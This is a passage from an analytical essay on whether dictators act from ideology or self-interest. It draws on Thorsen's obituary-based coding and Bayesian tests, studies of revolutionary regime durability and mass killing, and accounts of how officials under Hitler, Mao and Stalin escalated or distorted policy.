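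Some of this evidence fits self-interest better than Thorsen allows. Retiring long-standing colleagues removes people who might have challenged the ruler. Free education can pay for itself through higher tax revenue, and Lee kept an advisory role after he stepped down. The tax breaks are more convincing evidence of sincere belief, because it is hard to see what a ruler without Lee's beliefs would have gained from them.

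Pol Pot ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and regarded Khmer peasants as the country's rightful owners. His regime killed about a fifth of the population of eight million, including around 40% of city dwellers. It also killed party members and Khmer peasants whom it suspected of disloyalty. His persecution of ethnic Vietnamese antagonised Vietnam, a much stronger neighbour, whose army overthrew him. He then led the Khmer Rouge from exile for more than a decade, and defectors reported that in 1990 he was living in a guarded compound in Thailand and teaching his ideas to students. Thorsen judged that he met the criteria of harming his coalition, choosing a weak one and using excessive violence, and gave him half credit for a modest income because so little is known about it.

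Paranoia is the main alternative explanation, and several people close to Pol Pot thought he was paranoid. Thorsen replies that Pol Pot already showed signs of paranoia in the 1960s, yet stayed to fight for the revolution when he could have fled to relatives in France. Paranoia also wouldn't explain why the regime chose city dwellers and minorities as its enemies. Thorsen is less convincing in counting Vietnam as a member of Pol Pot's winning coalition because its army could remove him. That threat constrained Pol Pot, but he didn't depend on Vietnam's support as he did on that of his own commanders.

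Thorsen combined the results using Bayes' rule, starting from a 30% chance that each ruler was ideologically motivated. This was a compromise between the common assumption that dictators are selfish and the fact that these three looked like believers. Thorsen repeated the calculation starting from 10%, and again after raising the share of self-interested rulers who would pass each test by 10 percentage points. The table gives the resulting chances for each ruler.

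| Ruler | Start at 30% | Start at 10% | Start at 30%, more false positives | Start at 10%, more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyerere | 99% | 96% | 68% | 36% |
| Lee | 99% | 97% | 82% | 55% |
| Pol Pot | 99% | 96% | 77% | 46% |

The result depends much less on the initial probability that the ruler is a believer than on the estimates of how often self-interested rulers pass the tests. With the original estimates, Nyerere's record as a whole is about 240 times likelier if he was a believer than if he was self-interested. If 15% of self-interested rulers would pass most of the tests, instead of 5%, it is only about 5 times likelier, and the probability that he was a believer falls from 99% to 68%. That is a large drop, although Thorsen writes that it doesn't substantially change the results. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer to the truth.

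The calculation also treats the tests as independent, which Thorsen acknowledges they are not. Pol Pot's killings count once as harm to his coalition and again as excessive violence. Counting them only once would lower the 99% estimate for Pol Pot to a little over 90%, and the 77% estimate to about 55%. The case that he was a believer is still good, but it depends more on whom he killed and what he did after losing power than on the 99% estimate.

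### When the tests can't tell

Rulers can also deceive themselves. A ruler who wants to stay in office may come to believe sincerely that the revolution would fail without him. Repeating a doctrine may also lead him to believe it. The New York Review of Books cites Getty's view that official language shapes how people understand themselves, even when they use it out of self-interest. A ruler who has deceived himself would pass the test of private words, because he wouldn't be lying. But a belief he formed because it was convenient may not last once it requires a sacrifice, so the tests that involve one better predict what he will do.

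Sometimes a ruler would do the same thing out of belief or self-interest. When Ahmed Abdallah returned to power in 1978 in the Comoros, an island state off East Africa, he restored the powers of the Muslim clergy and made the country an Islamic republic. This matched the conservatism he professed, but many people and most of the local elite wanted it too. Both a believer and a cynic would probably have done it, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and the act does little to show whether he was sincere, even when added to many others like it.

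Abdallah's business dealings are more informative. He and a few partners controlled the sale of vanilla, and he had a near-monopoly on imported rice. When foreign governments and agencies urged him to grow more food for the population, he refused, because it would have cut into both businesses. He failed all five tests that applied to him, and Thorsen put the chance that he was ideologically motivated at 5%.

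Many rulers never face such a clear choice, or face it where nobody outside the regime can see. If everything an observer knows about a ruler fits both motives equally well, the forecast depends entirely on how common believers are among dictators.

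## How many dictators act on ideology, and what difference it makes

A forecaster can start from the base rate, the share of dictators who act on ideology. Thorsen tried to measure it and concluded that sincere aims clearly drove at least a quarter of recent dictators and may have driven more than two-thirds.

### A count based on obituaries

Thorsen took Svolik's list of dictators who held power between 1945 and 2008 and kept those who had ruled for at least six months and had since died. Major newspapers publish obituaries of most such rulers, often by correspondents who know the region well, so obituaries offer short, roughly comparable judgements of very different dictators. Thorsen collected 695 obituaries of 297 dictators, mostly from The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Independent and The Guardian.

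For one measure, Thorsen counted writers' direct statements about dictators' motives. A statement counted as policy-seeking if the writer called the dictator an idealist, a Marxist, a liberal or similar, credited him with visionary aims or with caring about the people, or wrote that he was trying to put an ideology into practice. It counted as office-seeking if the writer attributed his conduct to power, wealth or opportunism. Writers made at least one policy-seeking statement about 43% of the dictators and at least one office-seeking statement about 16%. Some dictators attracted both. An obituary of Norodom Sihanouk of Cambodia quoted an observer who thought that he deeply loved his people but "loved himself just slightly more".

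The other measure is Thorsen's own judgement of each dictator, on a four-point scale, after reading everything in the obituaries.

| Judgement | Share of dictators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very policy-seeking | 25% | Nyerere, Lee Kuan Yew, Pol Pot, Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt |
| Relatively policy-seeking | 44% | Josip Tito of Yugoslavia, Francisco Franco, Brezhnev, Pinochet |
| Relatively or very office-seeking | 31% | Suharto of Indonesia, Ceaușescu, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, Mobutu |

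These shares leave out 16 dictators who didn't fit the scale. Most of them didn't seem to want power at all. Some, for example, were officers installed to end a military dictatorship and hand power to civilians. Thorsen estimates that only 10–20% of dictators cared about almost nothing except power and wealth.

Thorsen also recorded conduct that journalists can report without guessing at motives. About 13% of the dictators clearly embezzled and 7% were clearly honest. For many others, the obituaries didn't mention corruption, which Thorsen took as a sign that they were probably clean. Writers described the lifestyles of only 119 dictators. Of these, 29% lived modestly, like Ibrahim Abboud of Sudan, who shared a one-storey brick house with his wife and five children, and slightly more lived lavishly. However, a modest public image can hide a fortune, as Thorsen says it did for Castro and Qaddafi.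 About 7% of the dictators gave up power entirely voluntarily, and another 22% did so partly voluntarily, for instance by accepting an election defeat they could probably have overturned by force.

### How far to trust the count

The 25% figure is much firmer than the 69% that results from adding the next category. Thorsen required very convincing evidence for the top score, and used the middle of the scale both for mixed motives and for uncertain cases. Sheikh Isa of Bahrain is in the second-highest category because his obituary praised his concern for his citizens, but Bahrain was so rich that he hardly ever had to choose between their welfare and his own. Manuel Odría of Peru, who is in the same category, held an election and did not stand in it, as a believer might, but his regime was unpopular and under pressure to leave. A forecaster could reasonably use 25% as a cautious estimate and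 69% as a generous one.

Thorsen checked the obituaries of 15 randomly chosen dictators against detailed case studies and found that they didn't generally exaggerate belief. Obituary writers may be too kind to the dead, but calling a dictator an ideologue isn't always a compliment. Thorsen also compared Western obituaries of a handful of dictators with Russian and Brazilian ones, since Western newspapers may have their own slant. The Russian and Brazilian obituaries portrayed the same men as slightly more ideological.

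Thorsen coded all 297 dictators alone. A trained graduate student recoded 50 of them and largely agreed, but rated some as more self-interested, mainly because the student treated ruthlessness as a sign of selfishness. Thorsen objects that a ruler like Pol Pot may be ruthless because of what he believes. The objection is fair, but it means the results depend on a debatable judgment about why rulers are cruel.

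A dictator's reputation may also have influenced the ratings. The ratings correlate at 0.63 with how popular the dictator was in his country when he died, where 1 would be a perfect match. People may like rulers who mean well, and Nyerere stayed popular even though he ruined the economy. But journalists may also credit successful rulers with good intentions.

The restriction to dead rulers probably matters most when judging a current ruler. Policy-seeking was most common in the 1960s, when many leaders of independence movements were in power, and the sample includes few dictators who took office in the 2000s. Official ideologies have become much rarer since the early 1980s, according to Guriev and Treisman's figures. This decline is weak evidence about private belief, but it is a reason to start with an estimate nearer to 25% than to 69% for a recent ruler.

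### Which dictators are likeliest to be believers

Thorsen expected dangerous routes to power to put off opportunists, who have easier ways to get rich, and to harden the convictions of those who took them. The data partly support this. On a scale from 0 (most office-seeking) to 3 (most policy-seeking), dictators who had been in prison before taking power, other than for minor offences, averaged 2.3 and the rest averaged 1.7. Former guerrillas scored high and hereditary rulers low. But dictators who rose within the existing government scored higher than Thorsen expected, and the overall link between a dangerous route to power and belief disappears when the direct statements are used instead of Thorsen's judgement.

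Dictators who were older when they took office scored higher. Those with university degrees also scored higher, though less reliably, and career soldiers scored lower. Former guerrillas were among the least likely to step down voluntarily.

The kind of regime makes some difference too. Using the classification by Geddes and colleagues, Thorsen's results imply these averages:

| Kind of regime | Average score (0 to 3) |
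|---|---|
| One-party | 2.2 |
| Military | 1.8 |
| Monarchy | 1.6 |
| Personalist | 1.5 |

Only the one-party regimes clearly differ from the monarchies, and every kind of regime had both office-seeking and policy-seeking rulers. The pattern is clearer when Thorsen measures how personal each dictator's rule was. In the most personalised tenth of dictatorships, two-thirds of the rulers were on the office-seeking side of the scale, while in the next tenth most were on the policy-seeking side.

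The rulers who came closest to unchecked power were more selfish than dictators in general. Thorsen thinks this is mainly because selfish rulers work harder to gain it. A ruler who values power for its own sake never has enough, while an ideological ruler stops seeking more once their position is secure and turns to carrying out their programme. If that is right, the low scores reflect who tends to win absolute power, and would be a poor guide to someone who gained it without a long campaign.

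The choice of base rate matters most when other evidence is thin. Suppose a ruler has harmed his own winning coalition for the sake of the doctrine, which Thorsen considers eight times more likely if he believes in it. An observer who started with a 25% chance of belief should now put it at 73%, and one who started at 69% should put it at 95%. An observer who started at one-third, for one of the most personalist rulers, should put it at 80%. All three would now bet that the ruler is a believer. Without that evidence, they would still be at 25%, 69% and 33%, and would make quite different forecasts.

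### What difference motives make

Thorsen then tested whether countries fared differently under the two kinds of dictator. For most measures of development, the method was to estimate an equation of this form:

income at the end = a + b × motive score + c × income at the start + d × years in office

Each additional point on the scale went with $397 more income per person (the number b) among dictators who started from the same income and ruled equally long. The scale runs from 0 to 3, so income per person rose by about $1,191 more under the most policy-seeking dictators than under the most office-seeking ones. The average dictator in the sample ruled for 12 years, so the difference is about $100 a year. The estimate uses data on 195 dictators, and the margin of error on the $1,191 runs from roughly $450 to $1,930.

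Other outcomes show the same pattern, though some of the results are fragile. This table compares the top of the scale with the bottom.

| Outcome | Under the most policy-seeking dictators | Does it hold up with direct statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Major welfare laws, in six possible areas | 0.6 more | Yes |
| Income per person | $1,191 more | In most versions |
| Infant mortality | About 11% lower | No |
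| Violent repression, on a scale from −3 to 3 | About 0.35 lower | Mostly not |
| Odds that a major civil war starts | About two-thirds lower | Yes |

Dictators' motives made no measurable difference to official working hours. Life expectancy rose faster only under policy-seeking dictators who had ruled for at least ten years.

Whether a dictator leaned left or right mattered surprisingly little. Left-wing dictators passed more welfare laws and right-wing ones built up more industry, but neither group clearly did better on income. The contrast between socialist Tanzania and capitalist Singapore is therefore a poor guide to dictators in general.

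Thorsen expected dictators with exclusionary ideologies to be worse for development and more violent. They did repress more on one of two measures of violence, and they were more likely to face small civil wars, defined as fighting that kills at least 25 people in a year. But incomes did not suffer under them, and rose by about $398 more for each step towards exclusion on a four-point scale. One likely reason is that these dictators most often excluded communists, who were seldom numerous enough for their treatment to affect the whole economy. Pol Pot was an exception, because he turned on a large part of the population. National averages also do not show how a persecuted minority fares.

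Thorsen scored exclusion by the ideology rulers proclaimed, so the exclusionary group includes office-seekers such as Kim Jong Il and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia. The data included too few dictators to test the effect of sincere exclusionary belief separately. The finding that policy-seeking dictators repress less is an average over many kinds of belief, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a ruler who believes some group has no place in the country.

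These results fall well short of showing that motives caused the differences. Including income at the start accounts for some dictators taking over richer countries than others, and the results barely changed when Thorsen also allowed for the kind of regime. But something else, such as a broad independence movement, could have both put a country on a better path and brought an idealist to power. The estimate is also in dollars, not percentages, so a few rich countries can influence it heavily. And Thorsen tried twelve outcomes with several methods, so one or two results probably arose by chance.

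A forecaster may not need proof of cause. If policy-seeking rulers reliably preside over more growth, the link is useful whatever produces it. Timing is a more serious problem, because the obituary writers knew how each country had fared when they described its ruler's motives, whereas a forecaster has to judge the motives first. Jones and Olken's study of deaths in office avoids this problem, but it can't separate motives from abilities. Together, the two studies make it plausible that motives matter for development, but they don't establish how much.

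### Revolutionaries who took risks and lasted

Averages over 297 dictators are a poor guide to the most committed believers, many of whom came to power through revolutions. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, studied regimes that began when a mass movement violently overthrew the old government, the state collapsed, and the new leaders tried to remake society by force. They found that only 20 of 355 autocracies since 1900 began this way, including those in Russia, China, Cuba, Iran and Cambodia.

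New governments in weak states usually try to make friends. Sukarno brought nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into Indonesia's first governments after independence. Revolutionaries tend to make enemies. The Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the main cities when they seized power, yet they abolished private property and refused to pay Russia's foreign debts. Cuba's new leaders tried to spread armed revolution across Latin America against the advice of their Soviet patrons, and made an enemy of the United States. Levitsky and Way argue that a desire for power can't explain why revolutionaries take such risks, and that ideology often can, because people who are certain of winning in the long run will accept great danger now.

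Lenin and Castro qualify Thorsen's view that a frightened believer puts personal security before the cause, since both kept pursuing their causes when they were weakest. A ruler who provokes powerful enemies before securing the capital gives unusually strong evidence of ideological belief.

Acting on ideology brought down some revolutionary regimes. Romanian troops destroyed Hungary's revolutionary government in 1919, less than five months after it took power, and foreign armies also overthrew the Khmer Rouge and, in 2001, the Taliban. But most revolutionary regimes lasted for decades. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and estimated that 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change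 Part II* puts the average lifespan at nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others.

The list of regimes allows a rough check on the 71%. By 2022, 11 of the 20 had lasted thirty years, seven had fallen sooner, and two, Eritrea and Rwanda, were still in power but younger than that. Without those two, the share is 11 out of 18, or 61%. The published estimate is higher partly because it counts the years Eritrea and Rwanda had survived. It may also omit the revolutionary governments of Finland and Hungary, which collapsed within months. On either figure, revolutionary regimes were more than three times as likely as others to reach thirty years, though there are too few of them for the exact percentage to mean much.

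Levitsky and Way think the regimes lasted because of the enemies they made. Radical policies provoked a civil or foreign war after 17 of the 20 revolutions. Governments that survived the fighting had united leaders, a new army and police force under the party's control, and no organised rivals left. In June 1941, after German armies overran much of the western Soviet Union, a few colleagues went to see Stalin at his country house. By one account, he apparently expected them to arrest him. They left him in power, and the regime lasted another fifty years.

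Revolution alone probably doesn't explain this durability. According to a review of the full book, *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), only six of the 20 regimes fully developed all three strengths. Five of those were communist, and many scholars would say the same of the sixth, Angola. Levitsky and Way left out 13 regimes because foreign powers controlled them. Several were communist governments in Eastern Europe that had not come from revolutions and still lasted for decades. Communist rule itself, with its single disciplined party, may explain part of the durability.

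Wars followed 17 of 20 revolutions, yet Thorsen found that policy-seeking dictators had fewer major civil wars. Both findings can be true because few of Thorsen's dictators had founded revolutionary regimes, and Thorsen did not count wars between states. A typical believer may well be a safer ruler than a typical looter, but one who has just taken power in a revolution is more dangerous.

A ruler's long survival also makes motives harder to work out afterwards. Castro's confrontation with the United States helped to keep his regime together, so an observer in the 1970s might have concluded that he sought it because a foreign enemy kept Cubans loyal. But in 1960 hardly anyone could have counted on that effect. A ruler's motives should therefore be judged by the risks that were visible when the ruler acted.

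### The dispute over mass killing

Scholars disagree most sharply about ideology's role in mass killing. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued in *Final Solutions* (2004) that leaders usually order it as a means to some important end, after milder methods have failed or seem too difficult. An army that can't catch guerrillas may massacre the villagers who feed them. In Valentino's account, leaders need enough armed men and a passive public, but not widespread hatred. Ideology can still supply the end. A government determined to abolish private farming will meet resistance from millions of people, and may decide to kill many of them.

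Jonathan Leader Maynard, in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), accepted that killers generally think in terms of security and strategy, but argued that ideology shapes that thinking by affecting whom leaders see as a threat, how dangerous they believe those people are and which responses they consider legitimate. Two governments facing the same rebellion might then act very differently, because one sees the rebels' villages as places to win over and the other sees them as enemy territory. On this view, a massacre can be both strategic and ideological.

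The evidence from Cambodia partly supports each side. Ieng Sary, Pol Pot's foreign minister, acknowledged years later that the regime had made up the plots it used to justify its purges. According to Levitsky and Way, scholars broadly agree that Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot purged their parties mainly to concentrate power. In those purges, at least, the leaders seem to have known that some of the threats were false. But the Khmer Rouge also targeted city dwellers and ethnic minorities because its doctrine defined them as enemies. A need for power explains those attacks much less well, since most of the victims were in no position to challenge anyone.

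Althaus and co-authors (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, listed the events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people, leaving out accidental famines and epidemics. They found 116, and the ten worst caused 68% of the deaths. They define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They concluded that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst events, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions were the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states. Across all 116 events, they link fanatical actors to 69% of the deaths and clearly non-fanatical ones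 to 16%.

This result follows partly from the definition of fanaticism, because anyone who commits mass murder has shown a willingness to use extreme means, which is one of the three criteria. The number eight also depends on how the events are grouped, since the list splits the Second World War into three entries. Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that such choices are debatable. They claim only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes of each of the eight events, alongside others such as economic collapse and the personalities of leaders.

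In the online discussion of the article, critics objected that people have never needed much ideology to commit atrocities. One argued that the Mongols, who tolerated many religions, conquered simply to build an empire, and that European colonisers would have fought for land and wealth whatever they believed. This critic compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. The critic blamed imbalances of power instead, because the Mongols and the colonisers both had overwhelming military superiority. The starting date also helps the case for fanaticism, because it keeps the Atlantic and Arab slave trades out of the ten. Each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800.

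Althaus and co-authors replied that a power imbalance doesn't determine how the stronger side behaves. The United States was far stronger than any rival between about 1990 and 2015, and they describe those years as among the most peaceful between states. They also doubt that the Holocaust or China's Cultural Revolution would have happened without fanaticism. The critic conceded that Stalin's Great Purge was so useless and self-destructive that ideology seemed the best explanation.

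The two sides partly answer different questions. Military superiority helps explain why conquerors could kill on such a scale, and beliefs help explain why some powerful rulers did so when they had little to gain. But beliefs alone can't explain every atrocity. In the Congo, Leopold wanted only rubber and ivory, yet he presided over one of the ten worst atrocities in two centuries.

We also can't judge how dangerous a typical believer is from a list of atrocities, because it leaves out all the believers who never committed one. Imagine 50 office-seeking dictators who each kill 1,000 people, and 50 believers, of whom 49 kill 200 each and one kills a million. The typical believer kills a fifth as many people as the typical office-seeker, as we would expect from Thorsen's averages. Yet the believers as a group kill about 20 times as many people, nearly all of them under one ruler. A forecaster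 who learns that a ruler is sincere should therefore expect less everyday violence but take the chance of a catastrophe more seriously, especially when the doctrine names a large group of people as enemies.

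## Allowing for the officials who carry out the orders

Whatever a ruler believes, other people have to draw up the lists, collect the grain and guard the prisoners, and they have careers, fears and opinions of their own. A forecast based only on the ruler's motives can therefore be wrong, because officials may do far more than the ruler asked for or quietly do less.

### Competing to guess the ruler's wishes

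It was unusually hard to get a decision out of Adolf Hitler. Kershaw (1993) notes in *Working Towards the Führer* that Hitler wrote only one major policy document in his twelve years in power, a 1936 memorandum on the economy, and didn't give his economics minister a copy. A former adjutant recalled that Hitler usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading files and thought many problems would sort themselves out if nobody interfered. The cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October, Hans Lammers, the official who linked Hitler to the ministries, had to beg for an appointment because he hadn't been able to give a detailed report for almost seven weeks.

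The ministries and party offices still had to act, so they did what they thought Hitler would want. Werner Willikens, a senior official in the food ministry, recommended this in a speech in February 1934. He said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything he intended to achieve, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. He added that those who did this well could expect sudden legal confirmation of what they had already done.

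Kershaw argues that people with no interest in Nazi doctrine also worked towards Hitler in this sense. A businessman who questioned a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry may only have wanted to take his customers, and someone who denounced a neighbour to the Gestapo may have been settling a score, but both furthered the persecution. Hitler ruled out a law to permit the killing of asylum patients and instead authorised it in a few lines on his private notepaper. Doctors rushed to nominate patients, and by mid-1941 the programme had killed more than 70,000 mentally ill and disabled people.

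The historian Hans Mommsen called the overall process "cumulative radicalisation". Agencies compete for the same task, and each can win favour by proposing harsher measures than its rivals do. When there is no working cabinet or independent court to stop them, the harshest proposal tends to win and becomes the starting point for the next round.

In the parts of Poland that Germany annexed in 1939, Hitler said he asked only that his regional chiefs be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the neighbouring Warthegau competed to do this first. Forster did it largely by registering Poles as Germans, while Greiser relied on deportation, segregation and murder. In May 1942, Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that it would be hard to keep secret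 and thought he should consult Hitler. Greiser replied that he saw no need to, because Hitler had already told him to deal with the Jews according to his own judgement.

Vague instructions from an inattentive ruler leave the most room for this kind of guesswork. Stalin, by contrast, sent out a stream of letters and directives and chaired the important committees himself. Later research showed that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs more than historians had thought, but usually because a favoured subordinate had come to him with a one-sided account.

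### The dispute over the Holocaust

Historians argued for decades over whether Hitler or the Nazi apparatus was the main force behind the murder of about six million Jews. "Intentionalists" such as Lucy Dawidowicz held that Hitler had wanted it since the 1920s and carried it out once the war made it possible. "Functionalists" such as Mommsen and Martin Broszat thought it grew out of improvised measures. On their account, officials packed Jews into ghettos to await deportation, found they had nowhere to send them, and turned to killing as a way out of a crisis they had created.

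The functionalists could point out that nobody has found a written order from Hitler for the genocide. As late as 1940, German officials were working on a scheme to ship Europe's Jews to Madagascar, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to kill them. Local initiative also mattered. Greiser recommended to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that 100,000 Jews in the Warthegau be killed, and Kershaw treats this as the start of the genocide there.

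But in January 1939, Hitler had publicly threatened that a world war would end in the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. He also knew what his subordinates were doing. In December 1942, Himmler sent him a report on the occupied east that listed 363,211 Jews as executed in four months. Even if he had ordered none of these killings, he could have stopped them.

Few specialists now hold either view in its pure form. Times Higher Education's *A last word on the Führer and Third Reich* describes Kershaw's earlier work as only moderately functionalist. Most historians now think that Hitler set the direction and approved the decisive steps, while officials in Berlin and the occupied territories proposed many of the methods and often moved first. They still disagree about when the regime decided to kill all the Jews it could reach, though most date the decision between the summer of 1941 and the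 spring of 1942. It is hard to date partly because Hitler, according to the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*, often watched a subordinate develop a policy and then adopted it as his own "irrevocable decision".

If officials proposed harsh measures on their own initiative, that is poor evidence that their ruler was moderate. Greiser and his rivals proposed ever harsher measures because they expected Hitler to approve, and he generally did.

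### False harvests and fixed quotas in China

Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was supposed to industrialise China rapidly while collective farms produced record harvests. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. Mao's beliefs explain the campaign, but not why the state kept taking grain from starving villages.

False reports are part of the answer. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials competed to announce miraculous yields. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By late September the record claim, from Qinghai, was 64 tonnes. All 22 provinces with figures for that year exaggerated their grain output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with the supposed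 surplus. In 1959 they cut the area sown with grain by almost a tenth and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes, while the real harvest was collapsing.

Ambition is one possible reason for such conduct. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, because full members had much greater privileges and power, while the next step up for a full member was the Politburo, which very few could enter. Kung and Chen found that excess grain procurement was about 3% higher under alternates, with about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

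This became a standard example of careerism causing a catastrophe, but the numbers are no longer safe to use. In 2023, the American Political Science Review's editors warned that the article might contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had compared officials ranked just above and just below the line for full membership. The gap in procurement at that line was three times the average gap between the two groups. That fits the theory, since officials who had narrowly missed full membership had the best hope of getting it. However, the doubts about the first study are a reason to be cautious about a follow-up on the same question.

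Officials may also have been more frightened than ambitious. In 1957, Mao invited criticism of the party and then persecuted the critics, many of them local officials, as "rightists". *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) collected the number of victims in 1,389 counties from local histories. Where the purge had been heavier, the surviving officials were more likely to report exaggerated harvests and to leave villagers with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person a year, roughly a subsistence ration. The middle half of counties had between 55 and 226 victims. A county at the top of that range would have had a famine death rate about 8% higher than one at the bottom, or 28 deaths per thousand people a year instead of 26. This effect is modest, so most of the famine needs another explanation.

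Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found a cause of the famine in the ordinary rules for collecting grain. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person a day, almost three times the 804 they estimated people needed to stay alive. People starved because some villages were left with enough food and others were not. Death rates were higher, not lower, in the provinces that grew more food per person.

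The planners estimated each region's harvest in advance from its past production, then took whatever exceeded the amount they meant to leave. They could not easily change the quota afterwards. So for any region:

grain left = grain the planners meant to leave − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

Suppose planners want to leave 250 kilograms of food per person in every province. They expect a fertile province to grow 400 per person and a poor one 300, so they set quotas of 150 and 50. Both harvests then come in 15% low, which was about the national fall in 1959. After meeting their quotas, the fertile province keeps 190 of the 340 it grew and the poor one keeps 205 of 255, so the fertile province has less to eat even though it grew more.

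Official harvest figures were unreliable, so Meng and colleagues reconstructed harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern against the 1990 census, in which a small number of survivors born around the famine years suggests that a county suffered badly. Across 19 provinces, deaths rose with the gap between expected and actual harvests, and by a rough calculation the rigid quotas explained 32–43% of famine deaths. Measures of local zeal, such as attendance at communal dining halls and the size of the 1957 purge, explained very little of the difference between provinces. Zealotry may still have contributed, because exaggeration common to every province would have raised quotas everywhere and wouldn't show up in a comparison between them. But the results do mean that a province with a moderate leader could starve simply because officials followed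 the plan.

How much Mao knew is harder to establish. Fan and colleagues inferred it from how the central and provincial governments used the grain they controlled. Beijing decided how much to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry peasants. By 1959, provinces with worse famine were already selling back more, so their leaders knew about the famine. Beijing didn't start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing had not known, though the same pattern would appear if it had known and put industry and exports first.

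Mao was also partly responsible for his own ignorance. In 1958 he forced colleagues who doubted his plans to confess their errors in public. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a new campaign against "rightists". After that, an honest harvest report could look like opposition. Officials produced the false figures under incentives that Mao had created.

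### Stalin's arrest quotas

The Soviet Union ran its economy by giving every factory a target. Paul Gregory, Philipp Schröder and Konstantin Sonin, economists who study Stalin's archives, explain in VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* that the regime judged the chiefs of its secret police, the NKVD, as it judged factory managers, on whether they fulfilled their plan. Police chiefs in 1937 asked for higher targets, whereas managers often hid what their factories could produce, because a good year led to a higher target the next year.

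On 2 July 1937, Stalin sent the regional party and police chiefs a Politburo decision about former kulaks (peasants whom the regime had classed as rich) and criminals who had come home from exile or prison. They were to register them all, have the most hostile ones shot, and report the numbers to Moscow within five days. On 30 July, Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, issued Order No. 00447, which Gregory, in *Lenin’s Brain*, calls a "cookbook" for the officials who carried out the terror. It set each region a limit for executions and another for sentences to camps or prison. Panels of three officials, known as troikas, would pass the sentences. The operation was to last four months, but it went on for sixteen. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* gives the totals:

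| | Initial limits | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | 75,950 | 387,000 |
| Camp or prison | 193,000 | 380,000 |

The regime executed about 682,000 people on political charges in 1937 and 1938, more than half of them under this order.

The regions influenced the first column and Moscow approved much of the second, so subtracting the first from the second does not show how much local police were responsible for. According to the extract from *Operational Order* (Ezhov, 1937), the limits were based on data from the regional police chiefs. *Regional Influences on the Formulation and Implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (Ellman, 2010) finds that the regions also influenced the decision to set up the troikas, the choice of target groups and the extension of the deadline. Getty goes further and argues that regional party leaders, who feared the elections promised in the new constitution,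 pressed Stalin for such an operation.

The order's full text, reproduced in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023), allowed regional chiefs to lower their quotas on their own authority but required them to ask permission to raise them. A reluctant chief could therefore have killed fewer people without breaking the rules, but many asked to kill more. The Bukovsky Archive (2017) lists several of these requests. In February 1938 the Ukrainian NKVD asked for its quota for executions and arrests to be raised by 30,000. That July the Belorussian NKVD telegraphed Stalin to ask for 2,000 more executions and 3,000 more arrests. In 1937 and 1938 a chief who found few enemies risked being treated as an enemy himself, so these requests may reflect fear as much as enthusiasm.

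Stalin and the Politburo could have refused requests for higher quotas, but they kept granting them, including one in January 1938 for 57,200 more people, 48,000 of whom were to be shot. When Stalin decided in November 1938 to end the mass operations, they stopped almost at once. He let Ezhov take the blame and had him executed in 1940. If the terror had been continuing without Stalin's support, it should have been harder to stop.

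Stalin may even have expected most of the victims to be harmless. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that a ruler with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill innocent people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 returned kulaks would join a revolt and the police can't tell which. A ruler willing to kill 19 innocent people to eliminate one rebel will have all 1,000 shot. The ruler chose this result, though to an outsider it looks like police running out of control.

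Some killing did go beyond what Moscow allowed, and Ellman counts this unauthorised terror among the regional contributions. We can attribute this part of the operation to the apparatus alone more confidently than any other part.

### Loyal officials and able ones

The police chiefs and provincial leaders in these cases were energetic, whatever their motives. Many rulers instead surround themselves with loyal mediocrities. Egorov and Sonin explain this with a model of a dictator and his vizier, or chief minister. An able vizier is better at judging whether a plot against the dictator is likely to succeed, and therefore better at choosing when to join one.

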